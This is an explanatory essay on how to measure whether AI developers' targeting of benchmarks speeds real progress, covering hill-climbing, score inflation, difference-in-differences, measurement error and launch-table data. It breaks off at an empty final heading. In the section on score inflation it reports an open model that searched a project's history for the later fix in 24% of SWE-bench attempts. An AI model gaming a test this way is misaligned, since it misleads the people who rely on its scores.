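# Measuring how strongly AI developers target a benchmark, and whether targeting speeds progress

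## Why targeting, and not just a benchmark's release, is the treatment to measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare models. The items can be exam questions, bugs in real software or photographs to describe, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the idea to data split into two parts. Model builders may use the training part however they like, and they compete for the best result on the test part.

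Under the definition used in *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a set of items with a scoring rule becomes a benchmark only once a community of researchers has adopted it as their shared means of comparison. Many datasets are never adopted this way. The paper's earliest example of a benchmark dates from the 1960s, when Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs put 1,800 handwritten characters on punch cards to compare methods of reading handwriting. Other laboratories asked for copies, which Highleyman posted at cost, and the dataset became the standard even though he thought it incomplete. It was still useful, since one method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy managed 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky re-ran it on their characters.

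Hardt considers it undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning. His main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which companies competed through the 2010s. He also concedes that this is hindsight, and nobody can observe how the same researchers would have done without benchmarks. It is still an open question whether, and by how much, giving developers a target makes the measured ability arrive sooner than it otherwise would.

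### What developers do with a benchmark

Developers check benchmark scores throughout training, long before they have a model to announce. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert says that developers use benchmark scores to choose the mix of training data, the training settings and which version to ship. *olmo-eval* (2026), which introduces a testing tool from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the routine from inside a development team. After every change to the data, architecture or settings, the team re-runs the benchmarks, records the results and checks whether a gain from a small experiment holds in the full training run.

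Hill-climbing is this routine with a strict rule about what to keep. The developer

1. picks a score to raise,
2. changes something, such as the training data,
3. runs the test again,
4. keeps the change if the score went up, undoes it if the score went down, and goes back to step 2.

The loop can take just a weekend. Cline's *A practical guide to hill climbing* describes how three people ran the company's coding agent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, diagnosed every failure and shipped fixes in that time. The company reports that the score rose from 47% to 57%. The fixes changed the agent, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Apple's *Improve your prompts by hill-climbing with Evaluations* teaches app developers a similar loop for rewording prompts. Osmani's *An Engineer's Guide to AI Code Model Evals* describes the version most relevant here, in which developers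 change the model or its training.

*MM-DataLoop* (2026) documents one such climb in unusual detail. The researchers tried to raise the scores of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on five benchmarks that combine images and text. In each of 34 rounds, they trained a new add-on to the same starting model with a different data recipe, keeping the other training settings constant. They then scored the result on the benchmarks and used the scores to plan further recipes. Because they used the same five benchmarks to choose recipes and to report results, the paper makes no claims for its scores beyond the study itself.

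A more cautious developer keeps some tests out of its development decisions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on Ai2's open language model, lists 43 tasks that the team used for those decisions and four other benchmarks that it held out to guard against overfitting (tuning a model to a particular test instead of the ability the test measures). Commercial laboratories seldom publish such a list. Lambert estimates that a laboratory tries to raise its scores on about 50 tests and reports a public subset of them at launch. He says that no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it targeted and which it held out. This makes it hard for outsiders to observe targeting intensity, the effort that developers put into raising their score on a given benchmark.

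### Three reasons why a score goes up

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 40 to 70 in a year during which every large developer worked on it. Suppose also that the score would have reached 55 without that work, and that the top-scoring model gets only 63 on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The 30-point gain then has three parts.

The first 15 points are general progress, which would have come anyway. Larger models and better methods raise many scores at once. Yao's *The Second Half* gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which was first shown to work on a single translation dataset and later drove progress in vision, language and many other areas. The gains on ImageNet are harder to classify. Hardt reports that models which rank higher on ImageNet also rank higher on many other datasets, which shows that the gains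 were real, but not whether the contest brought them forward or the same methods would have appeared just as soon without it.

The next 8 points, from 55 to 63, are the acceleration effect, the extra speed of progress on the measured ability that targeting causes. At the untargeted pace of 15 points a year, the ability would have taken about a year and a half to reach 63, so targeting brought it forward by roughly six months. People who expect a sizeable effect tend to think that developers run short of good targets. *Frontier Task Synthesis via Solution-Centric Evolution* (2026) calls building new benchmarks and datasets by hand a bottleneck for model improvement, although the paper proposes machine-made tasks as the remedy, and its case for them is stronger if the bottleneck is real.

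The last 7 points are score inflation, a rise in the score without a matching rise in the ability. Hardt compares a model with an inflated score to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. Developers can inflate scores unintentionally. According to notes from AI Engineer on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, similar puzzles and their solutions are on public websites that developers use as training data, so a high score can reflect both skill at new problems and familiarity with old ones. Models also find shortcuts, defined in shash42's *What does your benchmark actually measure?* as unintended strategies that raise scores without progress on the intended ability. Lambert cites an open model that, in 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench (a test of fixing bugs in real software projects), searched the project's history for the later change that contained the fix.

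Hill-climbing can inflate scores even when nothing has leaked and no model cheats, because scores vary between runs of the same model. By Lambert's figures, the standard deviation is between 0.25 and 1.5 points on most recent reasoning benchmarks. If a developer tests 34 changes that have no effect and keeps the one that scores highest, that score will on average be about 2 points above the model's true level on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 1 point.

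Freshly written items help separate the acceleration effect from score inflation, because no model can have memorised them and no developer has selected training changes against them. If the new items are as hard as the old ones, the part of the gain that carries over to them is more likely to be ability, and the part that disappears is inflation. A shortcut that works equally well on old and new items would still go undetected.

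In the example, an observer sees the 70 and can find the 63 by writing new questions, but can't observe the 55, which is what the score would have been that year without targeting. The only way to estimate it is to compare benchmarks that developers targeted heavily with benchmarks that they mostly left alone, and such comparisons are prone to well-known errors.

### Fire engines, and what counts as the treatment

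Suppose a city wants to know whether firefighting reduces fire damage. Firefighting is the treatment, and the amount of it that a fire receives is the dose. The city's files record how many engines were sent to each fire, including some that stood idle, but not how much work the crews did. The engine count is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the dose.

In the files, the fires with the most engines ended with the most damage, but this doesn't mean that the engines caused it. A fire that was already large when the first call came in draws more engines and also destroys more. Its initial size is therefore a common cause, a third factor that raises both the dose (the number of engines) and the outcome (the damage). There is also reverse causality, where the outcome affects the dose, because the dispatcher sends another engine when the flames reach a second floor.

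Benchmarks have the same structure. The treatment is targeting, the dose is targeting intensity, and the outcome is the speed of progress on the measured ability. Commercial value is a common cause of targeting and progress. Customers pay for good programming, so developers would put money and data into programming even without a test for it, and they also care about scores on programming tests. Reverse causality occurs when a laboratory notices that its new model does well on an obscure test and reports the result at launch, which leads rivals to work on the test. Progress can also reduce targeting, if developers drop a benchmark once the best models score near the ceiling. The distortion is harder to see than with fire engines, because nobody knows the effect of targeting beforehand. It could make targeting look more powerful than it is or hide an effect that exists.

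A benchmark's release is a poor measure of what developers then do. Its date is public and exact, so an analyst could easily check whether progress on an ability speeds up afterwards, but many benchmarks get little attention from developers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 large developers highlighted in their announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. AIME 2025, drawn from a mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, but the fifteenth most highlighted benchmark appeared in only 16.0%. These figures probably understate how many benchmarks developers neglect, since a benchmark that none of the 11 highlighted could not enter the dataset. They also cover only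 what developers chose to show, and a developer can work for months to raise its score on a benchmark and leave it out of the announcement.

An analyst who treats every benchmark release as the same event will underestimate the effect of targeting. If developers target one new benchmark in five, and targeting adds the 8 points a year of the earlier example, the average effect across all five releases is 1.6 points a year. An effect that small is easy to miss in noisy data and would wrongly suggest that targeting hardly matters. Release dates are also an unreliable guide to when targeting begins. Of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, Baack and colleagues date 28.1% to that year, 31.6% to 2024 and the rest to earlier years, so a before-and-after comparison centred on the release date will often use the wrong date. A laboratory may also have been working to improve its results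 on a private test of the same ability well before the public one existed.

Targeting intensity avoids these errors because it can differ between two benchmarks released on the same day, and can rise or fall over the life of one benchmark. It also permits a dose-response comparison, a test of whether benchmarks with a higher dose show faster progress. The price is that outsiders have to work with proxies, of which there are four:

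- appearances in launch tables, the tables of scores that developers publish with a new model,
- citations of the paper that introduced the benchmark,
- submissions to its leaderboard, the public ranking of results,
- developers' own statements about what they trained for.

All of these measures can reflect attention (how visible a benchmark is to researchers and developers) as well as targeting. For example, a critic who cites a benchmark to point out its errors raises its citation count without affecting how any developer trains a model.

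### What hangs on the answer

People who build benchmarks to track risks from AI have to decide whether to publish them, and some expect publication to speed AI up. Open Philanthropy faced such a decision when it was about to fund better measurements of what language models can do. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) expected the work to shorten the time to superhuman AI, because better measurements might attract investment by demonstrating commercial uses and might help researchers iterate more effectively on architectures and training. She thought the benefits outweighed this harm and asked 47 senior people in the field of AI risk whether they agreed. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. The survey asked about harms and benefits together, so it doesn't estimate the acceleration itself.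 Open Philanthropy later reported that several benchmarks from that round of funding were already being used to test models before release.

People still disagree about whether benchmarks speed up AI development. A commenter on the forum post *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Charlie_Guthmann, 2026) calls faster development by far the biggest drawback of benchmarks, because they attract investment and help companies learn how to build stronger systems. Only the second mechanism involves targeting. Investment would tend to lift progress on all benchmarks together, so comparing benchmarks would miss most of its effect. In an older discussion, *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, one participant argues that builders can use a benchmark for AI research to see where to improve. Another replies that developers already have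 plenty of benchmarks and that one more will make hardly any difference. The second participant is predicting an acceleration effect close to zero, and evidence could in principle settle whether that is right.

A publisher needs to know two numbers: the chance that developers will target the benchmark, and how much this will speed progress if they do. The average effect of a release is the product of the two, so a publisher can't recover either number from it alone, and the chance of targeting surely differs between a programming test and a test of a dangerous ability. A contributor to the same discussion, who had worked on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, did not want anyone to use it to make a model better at bioweapons. The reply was that with bioweapons, AI companies' profit motive at least helps the public, since their reason to use such a test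 is to make their products safer. If that is right, the main developers will not try to raise their models' scores on it, and the worry is only about the few people who would.

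## What a comparison across benchmarks would estimate

Someone who wants to know how much targeting speeds progress can start from a list of benchmarks, with the speed of progress on each and some measure of how hard developers worked on it. The simplest way to compare them is a linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data:

g = a + bT + cX + e

- g is yearly progress on the ability that the benchmark measures.
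- T is the dose, the targeting intensity that the benchmark received.
- X stands for other traits of the benchmark, such as the commercial value of the ability. In practice there are several, each with its own c.
- a is the yearly progress on a benchmark for which T and X are both zero.
- b is the acceleration effect, the extra yearly progress that one more unit of dose causes.
- c is the extra yearly progress that goes with one more unit of X.
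- e is everything else that makes one benchmark move faster than another, including luck.

If a is 0.50 and b is 0.20, an untargeted benchmark with X at zero progresses by 0.50 a year on average, and a similar benchmark with one unit of dose progresses by 0.70.

### When b is a causal effect

Any list of benchmarks will yield an estimate of b, but the estimate is causal only if e is unrelated to T once X is in the equation. That condition means that, among benchmarks with the same X, those with high and low doses would have progressed equally fast on average if they had received the same dose.

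This can fail if X leaves out commercial value. Suppose commercial value adds 0.30 a year to progress on an ability, and 80% of heavily targeted benchmarks test a commercially valuable ability, compared with 20% of lightly targeted ones. The comparison will then show the heavily targeted group progressing faster by 0.18 a year (0.30 times the 0.6 difference in shares), even if targeting has no effect.

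X should also include the calendar year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the general capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year on its scale until April 2024, and by 0.69 a year afterwards. If most of the heavily targeted benchmarks in a dataset are recent, a regression that omits the year will attribute some of that speed-up to targeting.

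An analyst should not control for everything. Developers who target a benchmark may buy training data for it, and that data may be what raises the ability. Including the amount of data in X would then remove part of the effect that b should measure. If progress itself raises the dose, controlling for more traits won't help, and the analyst needs a second equation that describes how attention responds to progress.

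The outcome also has to be the ability, not just the published score, or b will include score inflation. In the earlier example, an analyst using published scores would estimate the effect of targeting at 15 points a year instead of 8.

### Comparing doses needs a stronger assumption

Economists often estimate a treatment's effect using difference-in-differences. They take the change in an outcome for a treated group, subtract the change over the same period for an untreated group, and attribute the remainder to the treatment. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without treatment both groups would have changed by the same amount on average.

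*Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) analyzes treatments that come in different amounts, and its results apply quite directly to benchmarks. With two periods and no treatment in the first, the usual regression for such data gives the same slope as a regression of each unit's change on its dose, and g is already a change. The paper proves that the ordinary parallel trends assumption is enough to compare each dose group with the untreated group, but not to compare dose groups with each other.

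The table gives an invented example with three groups of benchmarks, in which parallel trends holds exactly.

| Group | Yearly progress if untargeted | Gain from a light dose | Gain from a heavy dose | Observed progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Lightly targeted | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Heavily targeted | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Comparing each targeted group with the untargeted group gives the right answer: the light dose added 0.10 where developers applied it, and the heavy dose added 0.40. Subtracting the lightly targeted group from the heavily targeted one gives 0.30, which overstates the effect of moving from a light to a heavy dose. That move adds only 0.15 for the heavily targeted group and 0.10 for the lightly targeted group. The difference between the groups is larger because the heavily targeted abilities respond better to any amount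 of work, perhaps because a computer can check the answers and training on them is easy. Callaway and colleagues use the term selection bias for the 0.15 that remains after subtracting the heavily targeted group's 0.15 from the 0.30.

To read the 0.30 as causal, an analyst has to assume strong parallel trends. Under this assumption, the outcomes of the group that received a given dose show how all the treated units would have fared on average at that dose. It rules out units receiving a high dose because they gain more from it. The assumption is hard to believe for benchmarks, since a laboratory with limited staff will tend to work on the tests where work raises scores more.

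Analysts often check parallel trends by looking at whether the groups moved together before treatment. This check can't show how the groups respond to a dose, because none of them had received one yet.

The problem is worse if every benchmark is targeted to some degree. Training on similar material may raise scores even on a test that no developer has worked on. If so, researchers can only compare more targeted benchmarks with less targeted ones, and all such comparisons need the stronger assumption.

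Dose-response comparisons can still support a causal claim. Callaway and colleagues quote Austin Bradford Hill, who argued in 1965 that the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked strengthened the case against smoking. But a common cause can also produce a gradient, as in the fire engine example.

A single slope can also hide which doses produce the effect. Callaway and colleagues re-analysed a study of American hospitals after a 1983 reform to Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Medicare stopped subsidising hospitals' labour costs but kept subsidising their buildings and equipment. The dose was the share of a hospital's patient days that Medicare covered. Comparing treated with untreated hospitals, they found that the reform raised the ratio of capital to labour by about 18%, which is 50% more than the single slope implied. The response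 to extra dose was large at low doses and slightly negative over most of the range. When they dropped the untreated hospitals, about 15% of the total, the single slope shrank by 78%.

A comparison across benchmarks could easily understate the effect of targeting. If the first few weeks of work on a test bring most of the gain, progress will look much the same for moderately and heavily targeted benchmarks, and an analyst who has only those two groups will conclude that targeting hardly matters.

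### The outcome scale can reverse the result

A rise from 45% to 55% and a rise from 85% to 95% are both 10 points, but the first cuts the number of wrong answers by less than a fifth and the second cuts it by two thirds. Statisticians often convert percentages to log-odds, which reflect this difference. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the first rise is 0.40 and the second is 1.21.

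The choice between points and log-odds can even change the sign of b. Suppose a heavily targeted benchmark goes from 85% to 95% in a year, and an untargeted one goes from 45% to 65%. The targeted benchmark progressed half as fast in points, but almost one and a half times as fast in log-odds, where it gained 1.21 against 0.82. The parallel trends assumption also depends on the scale. Two benchmarks that would have moved in parallel in log-odds would not have done so in points, unless they started from the same score or one started as far from 50% as the other ended, on the opposite side.

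Neither scale is the natural one, because gains on both depend on how many easy and hard items the benchmark's designers included. If 60 items all depend on one skill, a model that learns this skill will jump on either scale. Log-odds also understates gains near the top when the test contains errors. If 5% of the items have a wrong answer key, a perfect model scores 95%. A rise from 85% to 93% is then 0.85 in ordinary log-odds but 1.70 when measured against the real ceiling of 95%. An analyst can reduce these problems by comparing benchmarks that started the year at similar scores, and should distrust an effect that appears on only one scale.

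### What a common capability scale can and can't fix

Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group Epoch AI, place models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, and one comparison of benchmarks with high and low attention has used a scale of this kind. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%.

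They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The procedure starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty on large values. Adding the same number to every C and D doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α, so the data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The researchers fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the level of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year.

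The same gain in capability can raise scores by different amounts on benchmarks with different slopes. Suppose a model scores 50% on two benchmarks, with slopes of 1 and 3. If its capability rises by 0.55, its score rises to 63% on the first and 84% on the second. In log-odds the gains are 0.55 and 1.65, and dividing each by the benchmark's slope gives 0.55 both times. An analyst could use this division to compare progress on benchmarks that were built very differently.

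If the slopes are estimated from scores that targeting has already raised, the comparison can miss the acceleration that targeting causes. Suppose that general capability, C, rises by 0.50 a year and that a benchmark has a true slope of 2. Its log-odds would rise by 1.0 a year without targeting, and targeting raises that to 1.4. Because C depends mostly on the other benchmarks, the fitting procedure will account for the faster rise by giving this benchmark a slope of about 2.8. Dividing 1.4 by 2.8 gives 0.50, the same as for an untargeted benchmark.

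Estimating the slope only from models that predate the targeting would avoid this, but such models often score near zero on a new test, where the curve is flat and the scores contain little information. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

Using C itself as the outcome doesn't work either, because each model has only one C for all benchmarks. Gains specific to one test show up mostly in the gap between a model's actual and predicted scores on that test. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers optimised for different things. It could equally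 reflect score inflation, since any flaws in the scores used to build the scale carry over into it.

### Noise in the proxy and in the controls

Any real comparison has to use a proxy for T. Suppose the proxy equals the true dose plus random noise, and its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the true dose, is 0.5. Some benchmarks will then have a high proxy value only because of noise, and these progress no faster than others. The estimated slope is the true slope times the reliability, so a true effect of 0.20 would be estimated as 0.10.

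Controls make this worse. As the econometrics blog post *Classical Measurement Error* (2019) points out, the damage depends on how large the noise is relative to the variance that the other variables leave unexplained. Commercial value can predict how hard developers really worked on a benchmark, but it can't predict random noise. If the controls explain 30% of the proxy's variance, all of that comes out of the true half. What remains is 0.2 of true variance out of 0.7 in total:

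(0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.29

The estimate falls to 0.06, less than a third of the true effect.

This matters because few benchmarks have enough data to be useful. The table assumes 40 such benchmarks, a true dose with a standard deviation of 1, and unexplained differences in yearly progress with a standard deviation of 0.5. It also assumes that the controls don't affect progress. By convention, an estimate counts as distinguishable from zero when it is at least about two standard errors away.

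| What the analyst observes | Estimated effect | Distance from zero in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| The true dose | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| The proxy | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| The proxy, with controls | 0.06 | 0.8 |

The analyst would probably detect the effect using the true dose, but would most likely get a null result using the proxy and the controls, even though the effect is the same size.

Measurement error shrinks correlations less than slopes, because it multiplies them by the square root of the reliability rather than the reliability itself. A University of Notre Dame statistics handout, *Measurement Error 1*, gives the example of a true correlation of 0.70 that falls to 0.56 when the reliability is 0.64.

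One remedy is to measure targeting with two proxies. *Measurement Error & Attenuation Bias in OLS* (Healy, 2026) presents a method that Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv proposed in 2019 for laboratory experiments, where participants answer the same kind of question more than once and the analyst uses one answer to correct for noise in another. For benchmarks, the two proxies could be appearances in launch tables and developers' own statements. The analyst divides the covariance of progress with the second proxy by the covariance of the two proxies. If the proxies' noise is independent, it affects neither covariance, and the estimate is the full 0.20. But if both proxies pick up attention as well as targeting, they share some of their noise. If they share half of it, the estimate is 0.13.

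This reasoning assumes that the noise in the proxy is unrelated to progress. If developers add a benchmark to their launch tables because their scores on it have just risen, the error in the proxy is correlated with the outcome. The estimate can then be too high instead of too low, so a small estimate from a noisy proxy is not necessarily a lower bound on the effect.

Another problem is that controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of a false effect. In the earlier example, leaving out commercial value produced a false effect of 0.18. Suppose the analyst has a rating of each ability's commercial value, and half the variance of the rating is noise. With heavily and lightly targeted groups of equal size, adding the rating to X reduces the false effect only to 0.11. *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) makes this point in general and recommends using the suspected common cause as the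 outcome, a test that works better with noisy data. Here the analyst would regress the rating on the dose. Noise in an outcome makes the slope less precise but doesn't shrink it, so the slope would reflect the full difference in commercial value between the two groups. The test can show that the groups are not comparable, but it doesn't correct the estimate.

### Spillover

The regression also assumes that progress on a benchmark depends only on that benchmark's own dose, as do the difference-in-differences results. Spillover between benchmarks violates this assumption. Suppose that two abilities would each progress by 0.50 a year if developers targeted neither. Developers then target one, which progresses by 0.80, and what they learn raises the other's progress to 0.70. The comparison shows an effect of 0.10, although targeting added 0.30 to the targeted ability's progress. It misses the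 0.20 that both abilities gained because the analyst takes 0.70 to be the rate without targeting.

Spillover can also be negative. If developers moved staff and computing time from the other benchmark to the targeted one, and growth in the untargeted ability slowed from 0.50 to 0.40 a year, the comparison would show a difference of 0.40 instead of 0.30.

Positive spillover seems more likely between similar abilities. Training a model to reason through mathematics problems may well help it with programming, and probably helps it less with recognising birds. Two programming tests are a good pair for ruling out common causes, because they are alike in commercial value and in how easily a computer can check the answers, but spillover between them hides most of the effect of targeting. Spillover probably hides less of the effect between a programming test and a bird-recognition test, but common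 causes are harder to rule out because the tests differ in both respects.

A comparison across benchmarks estimates how much faster the targeted ability improves than the others. This difference can be close to zero even when targeting speeds up AI as a whole, because it leaves out any gain that all the abilities share. For someone deciding whether to publish a benchmark, that shared gain may be the larger part of the harm.

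### Dose per year and cumulative dose

Because g is progress per year, T should be targeting per year, but some proxies for targeting are totals. A benchmark with 400 citations after four years and one with 100 after one year both average 100 citations a year, yet an analyst who used raw counts would treat the first as four times as heavily targeted.

Cumulative dose, which is intensity times age when intensity is constant, is instead suited to estimating how much of the total gain since release came from targeting. Suppose developers targeted one benchmark at an intensity of 2 for one year and another at 0.5 for four years. Both have a cumulative dose of 2. If each unit of intensity adds 0.20 a year, targeting has added 0.40 in total to each, but 0.40 a year to the first and 0.10 a year to the second. An analyst who regresses yearly progress on cumulative dose would therefore find very different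 progress at the same dose.

Using total gain as the outcome solves that problem only if the equation also includes age. With untargeted progress of 0.50 a year, the first benchmark has gained 0.90 and the second 2.40. The difference of 1.50 comes entirely from the second benchmark's three extra years of general progress. Age also matters because older benchmarks tend to be closer to their ceiling, so their scores may rise slowly however hard developers work on them.

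Even the yearly version needs a decision about timing, since work that a laboratory does this year may not show until it releases its next model. *Event-Studies with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna) separates the size of the dose from the time since treatment began. It uses the example of fracking in American counties, where the dose is how promising the local geology is for drilling. In counties with an above-median dose, fracking raised employment by 2% one year after drilling began and by 7% after four years. In counties with a lower dose, the effect could not be distinguished from zero until the third year, when it was about 2%, so an analyst who looked only at the first two years would have concluded that a low dose had no effect.

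## Evidence from launch tables and model reports

Launch tables are the proxy closest to developers' decisions because developers choose every row. The tables are also public and dated, so anyone can count the benchmarks in them. Baack and colleagues did this for 2025, and their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, helps show how much a count can reveal about targeting.

### How the 2025 dataset was built

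The researchers chose 11 developers based on how well their models did in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two models, and whether Stanford's AI Index for 2025 listed their models as notable. Seven are American or European (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). They read the main announcement for each of the 139 releases and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. They left out model cards, technical reports and developer documentation because they wanted to know what companies advertise to the public.

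They also merged different ways of scoring the same test into one benchmark, unless the difference changed what was tested. When an announcement covered several sizes of a model, they recorded each size but counted them as one release in the analysis. The published percentages therefore seem to have a base smaller than 139. The shares for the first, tenth and fifteenth most highlighted benchmarks (46.8%, 24.5% and 16.0%) match 44, 23 and 15 releases out of 94. The three shares don't all match whole numbers out of 139, or out of the 112 releases that highlighted any benchmark.

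Appearances are spread very unevenly across benchmarks. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (the 63.2% reported earlier) were highlighted by only one developer, and 89 of these (38.5% of the total) appeared in a single release. The other 57 appeared in more than one release by the same developer, so they look more widely used when counted by release than by developer. Only 32 benchmarks were highlighted by four or more developers.

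To rank the benchmarks, Baack and colleagues used the geometric mean of the two counts:

popularity = √(developers × releases)

AIME 2025 ranked first, closely followed by GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench. Elsewhere, the paper calls GPQA Diamond the most frequently highlighted benchmark, which conflicts with this ranking. The table gives the ranks of nine of the top 15 benchmarks.

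| Benchmark | Overall | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| MMLU | 10 | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |
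| MMMLU | 11 | 8 | 45 | 8 | 19 |

The overall rank hides large differences between groups of developers. LiveCodeBench ranks 1st among open-weight models but only 14th among closed ones, and MMMU, a test that combines images and text, ranks 2nd among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones. An analyst who measures progress by the world-best score should count only the tables of developers who compete for that score. Otherwise, companies whose models never come near the record can give a benchmark a high dose.

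### Turning appearances into a dose

The simplest measure of targeting is the share of releases that include the benchmark. Counting the developers that include it can give very different results. Suppose 11 developers publish models for a year, and three benchmarks appear in their releases as follows.

| Benchmark | Releases | Developers | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 11.3 |
| B | 16 | 1 | 4.0 |
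| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

A and B have the same dose by release count, but A has eight times the dose of B by developer count. The popularity formula gives A 2.8 times the dose of B. It also gives B and C the same dose, although B appeared in four times as many releases as C.

None of these is right in general, because the best choice depends on how targeting would speed progress. B's 16 releases may be small variants that share one training recipe, so counting releases could count a single decision 16 times. That is a reason to prefer the number of developers. But if the best score depends on whichever company works hardest, one determined developer could raise the best score on B as fast as eight less committed ones raise it on A. The choice will also change the estimate of b, since the regression expresses the effect per unit of dose. An analyst should at least report the result for more than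 one version of the dose.

A benchmark's position in the table might indicate whether the company cares about it or included it for completeness. An analyst could, for example, give full weight to a benchmark in the opening chart and half weight to one further down. Benchmarking-Cultures-25 does not record position, so the analyst would have to get it from the original announcements, which the dataset links to. Position within a section would be hard to compare, because developers put the same test under different headings. Only 53.7% of the announcements that included LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes put it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

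A benchmark's share should count only releases that came after its publication, since earlier ones couldn't have included it. If 10 of 94 releases included the benchmark, but only 40 of the 94 came after its publication, its share is 25% instead of 11%. Calculating a cumulative dose also requires knowing when developers first reported the benchmark. A dataset that covers one year can't provide this for older benchmarks. For example, MMLU dates from 2020 but first appears in the dataset in 2025.

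### Where to draw the line between high and low

Many comparisons divide benchmarks into only two groups, which requires a threshold. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used one to choose which benchmarks to check for faulty tasks. They took the main capability tables from five release reports (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7), merged alternative names for the same benchmark and kept benchmarks that appeared in at least two reports. They reasoned that a benchmark several developers chose independently is important evidence of capability and not one company's favourite. They then dropped benchmarks outside the scope of their audit.

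Each of the five reports came from a different company, so any two reports represent two developers. It is less clear whether the companies chose their benchmarks independently. To show that its model beats a rival's, a company needs tests on which the rival's model has a score, so one developer's table can easily influence which tests the next developer reports.

The size of the high group depends heavily on the threshold. In the 2025 dataset, all 231 benchmarks qualify if the threshold is one developer, 85 if it is two developers, and 65 if it is five releases. Switching from the loosest of these thresholds to the strictest moves 166 benchmarks (72%) out of the high group. At least 20 benchmarks meet the two-developer threshold but not the five-release one.

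In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which test safety and 17 capability. They also listed which of the 56 appeared in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. The table applies three thresholds to their list.

| Benchmark | Releases out of 11 | One developer or more | Two of the latest five releases | Five releases or more |
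|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | high | high | high |
| BBQ (social bias) | 3 | high | high | low |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 1 | high | low | low |
| Model-Written Sycophancy | 1 | high | low | low |

The other 52 benchmarks are in the low group under every rule. The three that change group are all safety tests, so a lenient threshold would fill the high group mostly with tests that developers may report for reasons other than competition. BBQ is borderline under the middle rule because both of its appearances in the latest five releases are for Claude models. It would fail if the rule required two developers, as Wang and colleagues' rule in effect did.

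How researchers name and date benchmarks can also affect the rankings. Wang and colleagues treated all years of the AIME contest as one benchmark, while Baack and colleagues ranked AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 separately. Baack and colleagues also date SWE-bench Verified to 2025, although Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI announcement that introduced it in 2024. The later date would make it seem that developers adopted the benchmark faster than they did.

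### Larger collections of reported results

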